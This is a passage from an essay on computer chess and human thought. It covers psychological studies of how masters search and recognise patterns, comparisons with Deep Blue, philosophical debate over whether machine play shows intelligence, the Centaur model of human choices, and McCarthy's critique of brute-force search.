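| Speech recognition | How sounds, grammar and meaning combine | Statistics from recordings and text, with a search for the likeliest words | Word counts can do much of the work of written rules |
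| Machine translation | How two languages express the same meaning | Statistics from translated text, with a search for the likeliest sentence | Programs can find matching words without a dictionary |

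## How do human players find good moves?

A strong chess player usually finds a good move after considering a few dozen positions, whereas Deep Blue examined billions. Psychologists explain this with two abilities, recognition and search. Recognition means seeing a familiar pattern and remembering what tends to work there. Search means working through moves and replies in one's head, as an engine does on its internal board. Nearly everyone agrees that good players do both, but researchers have argued for decades about which ability separates a master from an ordinary club player.

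### Thinking aloud

De Groot, whose think-aloud experiments Shannon cited, was a psychologist and an international chess player. Between 1938 and 1943 he gave players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to treat it as part of their own tournament game. His subjects included two world champions, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. He published the results in Dutch in 1946 and later in English in *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978).

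In de Groot's best-known comparison, five grandmasters and five experts (strong amateurs) studied the same position. Their searches were similar. The grandmasters mentioned an average of 35 moves and the experts 31, and their longest lines averaged 6.8 and 6.6 plies. But four of the five grandmasters chose moves that would almost certainly have won the game, and none of the experts did. De Groot concluded that a master doesn't necessarily calculate further ahead, but sees almost at once what the position is about and calculates lines that matter.

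Five players in each group were too few to rule out a moderate difference in how much the groups searched. Euwe mentioned 76 moves, while the other four grandmasters mentioned between 20 and 36. The groups differed much more clearly in the quality of the moves they chose.

In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) gave the same position to 48 Swiss players, twelve at each of four levels from class B (rated 1600 to 1800) to master (2200 to 2450). The table compares his averages with de Groot's.

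| | De Groot's grandmasters | De Groot's experts | Gobet's masters | Gobet's experts | Gobet's class A | Gobet's class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of chosen move (0–5) | 4.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 | 11.3 | 14.9 | 18.5 | 16.7 |
| Positions mentioned | 35 | 31 | 58 | 58 | 57 | 34 |
| First moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Average length of line (plies) | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
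| Longest line (plies) | 6.8 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 6.1 |

Masters, experts and class A players mentioned almost the same number of positions, but the masters considered about half as many first moves as the class A players and often went straight back to the same move to examine it again. Their average line was also longer. Across the whole group, lines were about 0.6 of a ply longer for every extra 200 rating points, close to the half a ply that Neil Charness found in 1981 with weaker players.

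Search explained only part of the masters' success. Players' ratings accounted for 29% of the variation in the quality of the moves they chose, and still accounted for 18% after Gobet controlled for search depth and the number of positions searched. Some of the rest probably reflects recognition, but the experiment didn't measure that directly.

### Do masters look only a move or two ahead?

These experiments don't support the common claim that masters look only a move or two ahead. The average line was five plies, or two and a half full moves. The masters' longest lines averaged about four and a half full moves, and one master looked seven full moves ahead.

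The position may also have been too easy to show how far ahead masters can look. Gobet points out that a player with enough knowledge could see within nine plies that White was winning. When Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet later used very complex positions, stronger players searched more widely and more deeply, and some measures of their search were about ten times those in earlier studies. Strong players evidently calculate as much as a position seems to require.

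Looking further ahead doesn't always help. The longest line in the Swiss experiment, 23 plies, came from a class A player. Gobet suggests that this player kept going because he couldn't judge the positions along the way until he reached a very simple endgame. A master could have stopped much earlier. In a 1990 study by Pertti Saariluoma, masters examined an average of 52 positions when solving tactical problems, while two stronger players, an international master and a grandmaster, examined only 23. Because the top group had just two players, this is only a hint that the amount of search eventually falls as skill increases.

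How fast players search may matter more than how much they search. *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011) reports that grandmasters and international masters search faster than experts and class A players, and that both groups search substantially faster than players in earlier studies. The paper still supports de Groot's overall conclusions.

### Five seconds at the board

To test whether masters see at once what matters, de Groot showed players positions for between two and fifteen seconds and asked them to reconstruct each one from memory. Euwe scored 93% over fourteen positions and de Groot, who took part himself, scored about the same. An expert scored about 70% and a weaker player about 50%.

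Euwe's comments show that he used reasoning as well as visual memory. In one position he recalled that the black king had no free square, so a piece had to be standing next to it. He had already placed the other black pieces, so he worked out that this one "must be a Knight".

The best-known version of the experiment is in Chase and Simon's *Perception in Chess* (1973), which tested a master, a class A player and a beginner. The master was Hans Berliner, who named the horizon effect. Each player saw a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. In middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, Berliner placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the class A player 8 and the beginner 4.

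Chase and Simon then scattered the pieces at random. Berliner's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. So Berliner's advantage must have depended on the pieces being arranged as they are in games, rather than on a better memory in general. The evidence that he had no advantage at all on random positions was thin, though, because each player tried to recall only two random middle-game positions and two random endgames.

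### Chunks

Chase and Simon explained the result with chunks, familiar groups of pieces that a player remembers as single units. Short-term memory holds only about seven items, but a player can remember 20 pieces within that limit by seeing them as five groups of four.

Chase and Simon gave the same players a copying task to find where one chunk ended and the next began. The original position stayed in view to one side, and a camera recorded when the player glanced at it. Pieces placed after a single glance tended to defend each other, stand next to each other, or share a colour and type. Pieces separated by a new glance had these connections much less often. In the memory task, pieces placed within two seconds of each other showed the same connections as those from a single glance, so Chase and Simon treated a longer pause as the start of a new chunk.

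By this measure, Berliner's first chunk in a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 for the class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. About three-quarters of his chunks were pawn chains, castled kings with the pieces around them, or clusters of pieces of one colour.

Berliner recalled 7.7 chunks per middle-game position, while the other players recalled fewer than six. This didn't fit the idea that everyone's short-term memory has the same capacity, which implies that a master should recall larger chunks but not more of them. Chase and Simon suggested that Berliner might have organised his chunks into larger structures, or filled some gaps by working out where pieces normally stand.

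### From chunks to templates

Other experiments were harder for the original theory to explain. It held that a new chunk takes about eight seconds to enter long-term memory, so a master who sees a position for only five seconds should hold it in short-term memory, where another task would easily disrupt it. But *Five Seconds or Sixty?* (2000), by Gobet and Simon, cites experiments in which such tasks had little effect on masters' recall, and others in which masters recalled several boards shown one after another.

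Gobet and Simon proposed that some frequently used chunks grow into templates. A template has a fixed core and slots that a player can fill quickly. For example, the core might be the pawn structure that usually follows a certain opening, and one slot might hold the bishop's square. Templates can also link a position to promising moves, plans, a judgement about who stands better, and the kinds of endgame likely to follow. According to Gobet, players need years to acquire several thousand templates.

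In *Expert Chess Memory* (1998), Gobet and Simon repeated the 1973 experiments and again found that the two-second pause marked the boundaries between chunks. But their masters' chunks were much larger than Berliner's. The equipment may explain part of the difference, since the later players used a computer display and Berliner had to pick up real pieces.

Gobet and Simon also reviewed experiments with random positions and found that strong players usually remembered slightly more than weaker ones, although their advantage was much smaller than with real positions. Chunks can explain this too, because random placement sometimes produces a familiar group, and a player who knows more groups will recognise more of them. According to a rival theory, experts remember better only where the material follows the constraints of their field. In *The role of constraints in expert memory*, Gobet and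 Waters tested 36 players on positions randomised in several ways, and the results favoured the template theory.

Remembering a position is a different task from choosing a move. In one group of 25 players, ratings accounted for 72% of the variation in their recall of positions, but this doesn't prove that the stored patterns produce the good moves. Years of play could improve both memory for positions and the ability to calculate.

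### The case for search

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought his colleagues had overestimated the importance of recognition. In the 1980s and early 1990s he argued that chess skill depended mainly on search, general knowledge and accurate evaluation, and that de Groot's groups were too small to reveal differences in search. Gobet's larger experiment partly supports him, since average search depth increased with skill. Holding also found in his own experiments that stronger players judged positions better, including positions they had only imagined.

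Fast games also help test whether players rely more on recognition or search. Search takes longer than recognition, so having less time should hurt players who depend on search more. In 2004 Bruce Burns examined blitz tournaments, in which each player had five minutes for the whole game. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ordinary ratings, even though players had less than 5% of the usual time. Gobet and Simon had earlier studied exhibitions in which Kasparov played four to eight members of a national team at once, and concluded that having less time for each game hurt his play only slightly.

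But a high correlation between blitz and slow chess means only that roughly the same people win at both. They could all be playing much worse in blitz, and the best players might search faster than their opponents. In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a computer to check grandmasters' games and found more mistakes, and larger ones, in fast games than in slow ones. So extra time helps even players who know an enormous number of patterns.

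The two sides were always closer than the argument sometimes suggests. In a companion paper to their recall experiment, Chase and Simon wrote that a master searches from one imagined position to the next, and the patterns in each position suggest which moves to consider. Gobet adds that players also use recognition to decide when to stop searching, because they already have a judgement of a familiar position. On this account, recognition can make search deeper and shorter, which would explain why the number of positions players examine changes so little with skill.

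### Inferring depth from moves

Players who think aloud may leave out some of what they consider. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) instead used people's moves to estimate how far they look ahead. The participants played a game like noughts and crosses on a board of four rows and nine columns, where the first player to get four pieces in a line wins. The game has about 10^16 possible positions, so players have plenty of room to plan, but it is simple enough to model.

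Their model works rather like a chess engine with human weaknesses. It scores a position by counting features, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth, and repeatedly extends the sequence of moves that looks best for both sides. It discards moves with low scores, adds random error to its evaluations, and sometimes leaves out a feature.

To estimate one person's planning depth, the researchers adjusted the model to make the moves that person had played as probable as possible. If someone often plays moves whose benefit appears only three turns later, the fitted model will tend to build larger trees, because a model that builds small trees would rarely choose those moves. If someone plans well but occasionally fails to block an obvious threat, a higher rate of overlooked features explains that better than a smaller tree. The researchers then ran the fitted model and measured the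 length of the best line in its tree, counting both players' moves.

The model predicted 41% of 40 players' moves in games that weren't used to fit it, far better than random guessing. It also predicted, less precisely, how long people would think and where they would look. Observers who watched sequences of moves could tell the model from real players only 55% of the time.

Thirty people then played five sessions against computer opponents. Their strength rose by about 90 Elo points and their estimated planning depth by about one ply. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. Estimated depth also rose by nearly a ply among 1,000 users of a mobile app over their first 100 games. Neither group looked further ahead simply by taking longer over their moves.

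This is good evidence that practice deepens planning, but the estimated depths are less certain. The best-fitting values were between four and six plies, which is further than players said they looked ahead and further than some earlier studies found. The later moves in a line may be only vague intentions, and a version of the model that stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change gives lower estimates. Depth still increased with practice under a range of such stopping rules.

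Planning deeper doesn't guarantee better play either. In another experiment, thirty people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, they planned deeper but played no better. According to the model, this is because they also overlooked more features, which cancelled out the benefit.

The results don't settle the argument about chess masters, because the participants played only five sessions of a new game, while masters have played chess for decades. Four-in-a-row also has few hidden patterns to learn. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect that experts in chess or Go also rely on specialised knowledge of features. Even in four-in-a-row, better players were better at reconstructing the features that the model used to score positions. The researchers suggest that seeing these features more clearly lets players evaluate more positions in the same time, and so plan further ahead.

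*CogniPlay* (Rautureau and Piette, 2025) draws on both kinds of evidence to design a program that plays many games the way people do. One part would pick out moves that look good, and a search with limited memory would examine only those. If just one move looked good, the program would play it without searching. The paper cites earlier chess studies in which average search depth levelled off at about five plies among experts.

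### People and engines compared

| | Strong human players | Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Positions examined | An average of 58 among Gobet's masters, in about 11 minutes | About 23 billion in three minutes |
| Choice of moves | A few first moves, which the player often examines repeatedly | Every legal move, with pruning of branches that can't matter |
| Depth | About 5 plies on average and 9 in the longest line | About 12 plies on average and 30 to 40 in the longest lines |
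| Memory | Familiar patterns linked to moves, plans and judgements | Exact positions, opening and endgame data, and about 8,000 features for scoring |
| Typical errors | Overlooking a move or threat, or trusting a familiar idea too much | Missing what lies beyond the search, or scoring a position wrongly |

Gobet's masters mentioned about five positions a minute. Deep Blue searched 126 million a second, which is about 1.6 billion times as fast. Thinking aloud probably makes people look slower than they are, but if the masters silently considered ten positions for each one they mentioned, Deep Blue would still have been more than 100 million times as fast.

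Human memory makes up for some of this because one pattern applies to many positions. An engine's transposition table helps only when exactly the same position comes up again, but a master can use what they know about a castled king even if the rest of the board is new. Patterns also help a master decide which moves to search, whereas Deep Blue used its features mainly to score positions.

The same patterns can mislead a player. When Saariluoma gave masters positions with two ways to force checkmate, they usually chose the familiar one, even though it took more moves. A full-width engine that searched deep enough to find both would not favor a mate because it was familiar. Its mistakes come from its evaluation and the limits of its search, so they can recur in similar positions.

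## Did the machines' victories show anything about human thought?

Kasparov and Deep Blue both found strong moves, but in very different ways. Many philosophers and scientists concluded that the machine's win showed nothing about how people think. Others replied that nobody can observe most of what a grandmaster's brain does, so the difference might be smaller than it seems.

People also argued about whether Deep Blue was intelligent, which is a separate question. A machine could be intelligent without resembling a person, and psychologists could learn something about people from a program that wasn't intelligent.

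### The same result by a different process

In a 1999 New York Review of Books review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher John Searle argued that Kasparov was consciously studying a position and planning what to do, while Deep Blue was manipulating symbols that meant nothing to it. Searle wrote that the symbols could just as well have stood for dance steps.

Searle supported this with a thought experiment, the Chess Room. A man who doesn't know chess is locked in a room and receives symbols that mean nothing to him but describe chess positions. He follows a rule book to choose which symbols to pass back, and he wins. People outside conclude that he understands chess, but he doesn't. Searle argued that a computer can't understand chess just by following the same rules.

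Critics of such arguments usually answer that the man is only one part of the system, and that any understanding would belong to the whole. The example also understates the work involved. A man who examined one position a second would need about 720 years to examine as many as Deep Blue did in three minutes, so intuitions about what such a room understands may be unreliable.

Even if the Chess Room argument succeeds, it doesn't show that Deep Blue is irrelevant to psychology. Searle points out that a computer simulation of digestion can't digest a pizza, but a physiologist could still learn about digestion from the simulation if it worked the way a stomach does. So Searle's claim that Deep Blue is of "no interest whatever" for human psychology needs a further premise, that Deep Blue didn't work the way a human player does. He supplies it by comparing Deep Blue to a pocket calculator, which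 gets sums right without showing how people do them.

In *IBM's Gambit Declined*, Mickey Z quotes Noam Chomsky as saying that whether machines "play" chess is a question about how we use words, while whether a chess program could teach us anything about human thought is a question of fact. Chomsky's answer to the second question is "certainly not", because the best programs win by exploiting the speed of computers. He also describes grandmasters spending years programming in answers to nearly every possible problem. That describes Deep Blue poorly, since its hand-made opening book held about 4,000 positions, but his conclusion depends only on the point about speed.

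Simon disagreed. In February 1996, after Kasparov had beaten the first version of Deep Blue, Simon said that he "would call what Deep Blue does thinking" (*Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report in The Spokesman-Review). In his view, human thought combines recognition with selective search, and Deep Blue combined similar elements in different proportions. He admitted that he hadn't expected brute force to bring computers level with people. After the 1997 match, the philosopher Tim van Gelder made a similar argument in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (1997). He wrote that the secret of good chess is to ignore the overwhelming majority of move sequences, and that Deep Blue used rules of thumb to do this.

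Deep Blue relied largely on search itself to decide which lines to pursue, whereas a grandmaster ignores most moves without refuting them. Psychologists want to explain the grandmaster's kind of selection, but Deep Blue mostly did without it, and its builders weren't trying to explain it. Searle told Hoekenga (2007), in *Mind over Machine*, that the only question worth answering with a chess machine is how grandmasters cut through the possibilities so quickly.

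### Could a grandmaster be searching without knowing it?

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, replied to the critics in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, three days after the 1997 match. He agreed that the machine had little intelligence, because it was so narrow. It couldn't recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. But he rejected the argument that searching "blindly" meant it had no intelligence at all.

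McDermott argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that aren't intelligent. A single neuron doesn't understand chess, yet Kasparov's brain is made of neurons. If a system that works through unintelligent steps couldn't be intelligent, people couldn't be intelligent either.

He also asked how anyone knows that grandmasters don't examine 200 million positions a second. People are unaware of most of what happens in their brains, so the usual answer, that grandmasters aren't aware of doing this, doesn't settle the question. Nobody can tell by introspection how they recognise a spoken word, for example. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes from comparing the position with 10,000 others. We call it insight because the grandmaster notices only the right one coming to mind, but we would call the same comparisons mechanical if we saw a computer make them one at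 a time.

The argument about simple steps seems right, but it shows only that blind steps are compatible with intelligence, not that Deep Blue's steps amounted to it. The argument about introspection removes one reason to believe that grandmasters and Deep Blue work differently, but it gives no reason to believe that they work alike. McDermott didn't claim that they do, and he said he tended to agree that grandmasters don't search as Deep Blue did.

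The brain's raw capacity alone doesn't rule out a hidden search. A brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each performs 100 simple operations a second, the brain performs nearly 70,000 operations for every position Deep Blue examined in the same time, though most of those neurons serve other functions.

People's mistakes are much better evidence that human thought differs from machine search, because they don't depend on what players say about their own thoughts. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then the world champion, overlooked a checkmate in one move against the program Deep Fritz. A full-width search of two plies, his own move and the reply, would have found it. In the experiments on players, masters who had two ways to force mate usually chose the familiar one even when it was longer. If grandmasters had an unconscious search like Deep Blue's and could use its results, these mistakes would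 be very hard to explain.

McDermott thought that Deep Blue and chess masters at least "speak the same language", since a master could read a log of the machine's calculations. Kasparov's experience suggests that they had less in common than that. IBM gave him the printouts the day after the match, and according to Hoekenga, he was upset that they listed the lines the computer had considered but not why it had chosen one, which another grandmaster could have partly explained.

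### Zeroing in and counting out

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had already drawn a sharper distinction between players and programs in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. Dreyfus based it on a record that Newell and Simon had published of a player thinking aloud. The player first notices that an enemy rook is undefended. He then works out that if he pushes a pawn and the bishop retreats, he can give check with his queen and win the rook.

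Dreyfus called the second part "counting out", going through possibilities one after another, which programs also did. He called the first part "zeroing in", which he thought was a different kind of process. Players consider fewer than 100 positions when choosing a move, so this player couldn't have found the rook by checking every piece and its possible defenders. Dreyfus suggested that information from the whole board stays at the edge of a player's awareness and makes some areas look promising or dangerous. In the same way, the front of a familiar house looks thicker than a stage set because we are dimly aware of the rooms behind it.

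He anticipated McDermott's suggestion of unconscious computation and asked why a player who could accurately count out thousands of possibilities unconsciously would stop at the rook and continue slowly and awkwardly by conscious effort. He also asked what a conscious version of the same process would add if the unconscious counting was no good.

This is a strong argument against players running a hidden version of Deep Blue's search, but a much weaker one against other kinds of computation. A quick, rough process could suggest where to look, and a slow, accurate one could check the suggestion. Mac Hack already worked this way, with a plausible-move generator followed by a search. Chase and Simon later suggested that players might zero in by recognising familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, and Simon and others wrote programs that implemented parts of this account. Dreyfus was probably right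 that noticing the rook differs from counting out, but that gave him no good reason to think that a digital computer couldn't notice it.

Hubert Dreyfus counted chess among the activities in which significant progress would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example. He also wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess".

In 1967, Seymour Papert of MIT arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost. A computing newsletter printed the game with that last quotation as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction. He gave Hoekenga the same answer forty years later: "When I said it, it was true."

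The literal sentence may well have been true in 1965, and losing a single game to a program doesn't refute it. Papert was more interested in the theory behind it. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he presented Dreyfus with a dilemma. If Mac Hack counted as significant progress, then Dreyfus's evidence for a limit on computers was unreliable. If it didn't count because it couldn't beat the world champion, then Dreyfus was only denying that computers would be superhuman, which was no reason to call researchers deluded.

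Mac Hack's tournament results made the first half of this dilemma serious, and Deep Blue, an entirely digital machine, made it decisive. Strong chess did not require a new kind of computer. But neither program refuted what Dreyfus had said about people. Both avoided zeroing in or replaced it with something cruder, and a person who loses to such a program may still be zeroing in.

Sources disagree about whether Dreyfus predicted that computers would never play formidable chess. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* attributes to his 1992 book the claim that formidable chess computers would forever remain science fiction. Hoekenga writes that Dreyfus had spent years fighting the rumour that he believed any such thing. Even on the milder reading, his 1965 theory tied a claim about human experience to a forecast about machines, and only the forecast failed.

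### What chess turned out not to require

Deep Blue did refute a belief that many well-informed people had held. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might refuse a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis recalls finding the idea far-fetched even then. But Kasparov said something similar in 1989. He thought a computer that could beat the world champion would also be able to write the best plays and know everything about history and literature, and he considered that impossible.

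Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but couldn't even play checkers, so it didn't have general intelligence. Beating the champion therefore doesn't require general intelligence.

Deep Blue had no general intelligence of its own, yet it chose the moves that beat Kasparov, which Hofstadter had thought impossible. One possible objection is that the intelligence was in the programmers. Searle wrote that Kasparov's real opponent was a team of engineers, and building Deep Blue certainly took general intelligence. But none of the engineers could have beaten Kasparov, and they didn't choose the moves during the games.

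Hofstadter had changed his mind before the final result. In February 1996, when Deep Blue had won one game against Kasparov but lost the match, he said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He now believed that a player could bypass deep thinking, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings", though Kasparov might still be a deep thinker. The result shows that a machine can play chess well without general intelligence, but people may still need general intelligence to do so.

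McDermott used the same comparison to support nearly the opposite conclusion. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. The two men seem to agree about what happened inside the machine, but they differ over whether "thinking" describes an achievement, like "flying", or one way of achieving it, like "flapping". Chomsky regards this kind of disagreement as a matter of usage.

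Van Gelder's explanation of why chess was so separable from the rest of thought still seems useful. Chess is a formal system in which every position and move is precisely defined and nothing outside the board matters. But the right answer to "How are you doing?" in an ordinary conversation depends on who is asking, where and in what tone. He concluded that Deep Blue had real intelligence of a formal kind but no common sense, and he thought that giving computers common sense might take centuries. He badly misjudged the timing, since computers were holding ordinary conversations about 25 years later, but Deep Blue's success contributed little to that progress.

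### Withdrawing the word "intelligence"

Researchers often complain that people stop calling an ability intelligent as soon as a machine has it. This is known as the AI effect, and Hoekenga calls it "disappearing AI". Henry Lieberman of the MIT Media Lab gave her the example of reading printed text, which began as a difficult problem in AI. People stopped thinking of it as AI once the software came free with every scanner. He compared it to a magic trick that no longer seems like magic once you know how it works.

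Many people denied that Deep Blue's chess showed real intelligence. The columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote on the Washington Examiner's website that brute-force calculation "is not artificial intelligence". According to The Wilson Quarterly, the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord argued that chess could in theory be reduced to mathematical operations and that the true test was the ability to create, for example by writing fiction. IBM also played down the machine's intelligence. Humanist's *Deep Blue and human intelligence* quotes Murray Campbell, one of its builders, as saying there was "no psychology at work" in it. Van Gelder suspected that IBM had a commercial motive, namely that it didn't want the public to see it as Dr Frankenstein.

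Sometimes, though, dropping a test is the right response. A win at chess is evidence of general intelligence only to the extent that machines with general intelligence are more likely to win than machines without it:

odds after the win = odds before × P(win, if intelligent) / P(win, if not).

Suppose the odds are 100 to 1 against a new machine being generally intelligent. In 1960, a person might have thought that an intelligent machine was 1,000 times as likely as any other machine to beat the world chess champion. A win would then have made the odds 10 to 1 in favour. After seeing how Deep Blue worked, the same person might realise that chess was a poor test of general intelligence and reduce the 1,000 to 2. An identical win by the next machine would then leave the odds at 50 to 1 against.

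By the same reasoning, people can still admire Kasparov without being inconsistent. Nobody can examine 126 million positions a second, so a person who plays well must be using some other method. A person's win is still evidence of whatever abilities that method requires.

Rejecting a test only because a machine passed it is moving the goalposts. Being able to see how the machine works isn't a good enough reason either, because by McDermott's argument a complete explanation of human intelligence would look just as mechanical. A better reason is that the machine's method doesn't extend to the other abilities the test was supposed to represent, which was plainly true of Deep Blue. Critics can also show good faith by naming the next test in advance and accepting the result. Language models now write fiction on request, so anyone who proposed writing fiction as a test in 1997 has to accept the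 result or explain what is wrong with the test apart from the outcome.

By this standard, Deep Blue's critics should be judged differently from one another. Hofstadter held a definite belief about chess, saw it fail and said so. Searle never treated performance as a test. In his review he assumed for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted, and he still denied that this would make them conscious. His view may be wrong, but Deep Blue's victory did not require him to change it. Krauthammer used "artificial intelligence" to mean the imitation of human thinking, which had been Newell and Simon's aim. The computer scientist Richard Korf objected when IBM used the term in the same way, because he thought the field included any technique that lets machines do tasks requiring intelligence. That disagreement was largely about terminology, and he told Hoekenga ten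 years later that it no longer bothered him much.

In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked whether people had learned that machines could think or that chess wasn't such a deep game after all. Bioethics Today quotes his reply to those who said that computers weren't really playing chess: "Well, then, what would be really playing chess?" Searle's answer is that a player must know that the pieces are chess pieces. Critics who say only that machines play differently from people haven't answered the question.

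### What an engine and a player could share

The claim that two systems work "in the same way" is vague. David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, made it more precise in the early 1980s by separating three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information.

| Marr's level | Strong human player | Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Computational: what problem does the system solve? | Find a move that leads to a good result against good replies | The same |
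| Algorithmic: what steps and representations does it use? | Familiar patterns suggest a few moves, and the player looks ahead along those | A full-width search with alpha-beta and extensions, and about 8,000 features for scoring positions |
| Physical: what carries out the steps? | Neurons | 480 chess chips and 30 general-purpose processors |

Deep Blue and Kasparov were alike at the computational level, but this is a weak similarity, because the rules of chess impose it on anyone who tries to win. Shannon's imaginary dictionary, which lists the right move for every position, would share it too. People are also arguably solving a somewhat different problem, which is to find a good enough move before the clock runs out, with very limited attention.

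Even this much similarity makes engines useful to psychologists. Researchers can measure people's mistakes using an engine's estimates of how good each move is. Chabris and Hearst did this to compare grandmasters' fast and slow games. Searle's "no interest whatever" is therefore too strong, although the engine here only measures mistakes and doesn't by itself explain them.

At the algorithmic level, people and chess programs both look ahead, expect good replies and judge the positions they reach. They differ in how they choose what to look at, and most explanations of chess skill would have to address that difference. Chomsky's "certainly not" is therefore fair for programs built only to win, but not for every program that searches. Van Opheusden and colleagues' model of four-in-a-row players also searches, but they gave it human weaknesses and fitted it to people's moves. Unlike a record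 of wins, its partial success in predicting thinking times as well as moves is evidence about the steps people take.

A machine's moves can be very misleading about how it chose them. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, described a pawn sacrifice by Deep Blue in 1996 as a "wonderful and extremely human move". He later learned that the machine had calculated far enough ahead to find that it would win the pawn back. In the first game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue made a move that he couldn't explain, and he wondered whether a person had interfered or the machine had shown real ingenuity. According to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, Campbell revealed long afterwards that the move was the result of a glitch. The program had failed to settle on a best move, and a safeguard made it play one at random.

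### Predicting people without explaining them

This dispute now concerns language models. In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published a model called Centaur in *Nature*. They took an existing language model and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people it hadn't been trained on, nearly always better than the models psychologists had designed for particular experiments. It also did well on some tasks that differed from those in its training. Its developers presented it as a step towards a unified model of human cognition.

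Centaur meets a much stricter standard than Deep Blue, which only had to win. Centaur has to reproduce what people do, including their mistakes. But the old objection still applies, because a model can make the same choices as people through a different process.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour but not of cognition, because it predicts choices without proposing any mechanism that produces them. The paper adds that a system of this kind could probably learn any data with enough statistical regularity, including data from animals, machines or invented people who behave as no human does. This seems to be the strongest point against Centaur. A theory of memory, for example, should explain why people can hold about seven items and not seventy. If Centaur would have learned seventy just as readily from different data, its success with seven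 doesn't explain why the limit exists.

Centaur can predict people's choices in unfamiliar tasks, which is harder than repeating its training data, so it has evidently learned something general about how people behave. But a model can learn patterns of behaviour that hold across tasks without having anything like the human mechanism that produces them.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that comparing outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. It says Centaur's supporters assume functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system's parts do, not what they are made of, without defending it. It also rejects the argument that Centaur must resemble a brain because it is a neural network, since artificial networks differ fundamentally from biological ones.

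The complaint about outputs is sound, but functionalism may be the wrong target. Most functionalists care about how a system's internal states affect one another as well as what it does, so they too would want evidence of what happens inside Centaur before saying that it thinks as people do. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur's internal activity predicted human brain activity better after the extra training than before. That is relevant evidence, but a statistical relationship between two sets of measurements falls well short of showing that the same steps produced both.

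Centaur may be more useful as a research tool, much as chess engines are for studying players' errors. Binz and colleagues tried this with an experiment in which people chose between products based on experts' ratings. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted but a simpler model missed, and used them to revise the simpler model until it predicted about as well as Centaur. The revised model consists of a few explicit steps, so psychologists can test whether people follow them.

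## What did AI research lose by pursuing playing strength?

In June 1997, a month after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, McCarthy reviewed a history of computer chess for Science. He wrote that the field had developed much as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. They would have learned some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

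McCarthy wrote that Deep Blue used many millions of times more computing than a person needs to play at its level, and he took this as a sign of how little researchers understood about intelligence. Human players do three things that he thought programs would need for problems harder than chess: they choose which moves to consider, reject a move because it resembles one they have already rejected, and divide a position into parts. Early programs did the first two, but programmers later gave them up, "substituting computer power for thought".

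### Choosing moves, and rejecting them by analogy

McCarthy accepted that programmers had good reason to stop having their programs select which moves to examine, because the programs kept discarding good ones. But he thought chess programs could manage without selection because a chess position has only about 40 legal moves. A Go position can have as many as 361, so he expected that even a computer would have to be selective there.

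*Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess* (Brudno, 2000) explains how alpha-beta removed the incentive to make programs better at picking out good moves. Suppose a program's move generator picks out the right move four times in five. A selective program that relies on it blunders one move in five, so its programmer badly needs a better generator. A full-width program uses the same generator only to decide which moves to try first. When the generator is wrong, the search takes longer but still finds the right move if it is deep enough, so the programmer can leave the generator alone and work on something else.

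The idea of rejecting moves by analogy came from the group behind the Moscow program of 1966 and Kaissa. In *The Method of Analogy*, Adelson-Velsky, Arlazarov and Donskoy (1988) observe that a game-playing program often inspects the same thing many times, whereas a person who has studied a situation once will reuse the conclusion. Reuse is risky because a tiny change on the board can alter the result. They call a change that does this essential to the line of play. A program that uses analogies therefore needs a definition of when two moves in different positions count as the same, and a way to recognise essential changes.

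Suppose, for example, that White's king stands on the back row behind three pawns that haven't moved, and Black threatens checkmate by bringing a rook down an open file to that row. The program, playing White, first considers pushing a pawn one square on the far side of the board. It searches the move, finds the checkmate and rejects the push. It also records what the checkmate depended on: the file was open, no White piece could capture or block the rook, and the king had nowhere to go.

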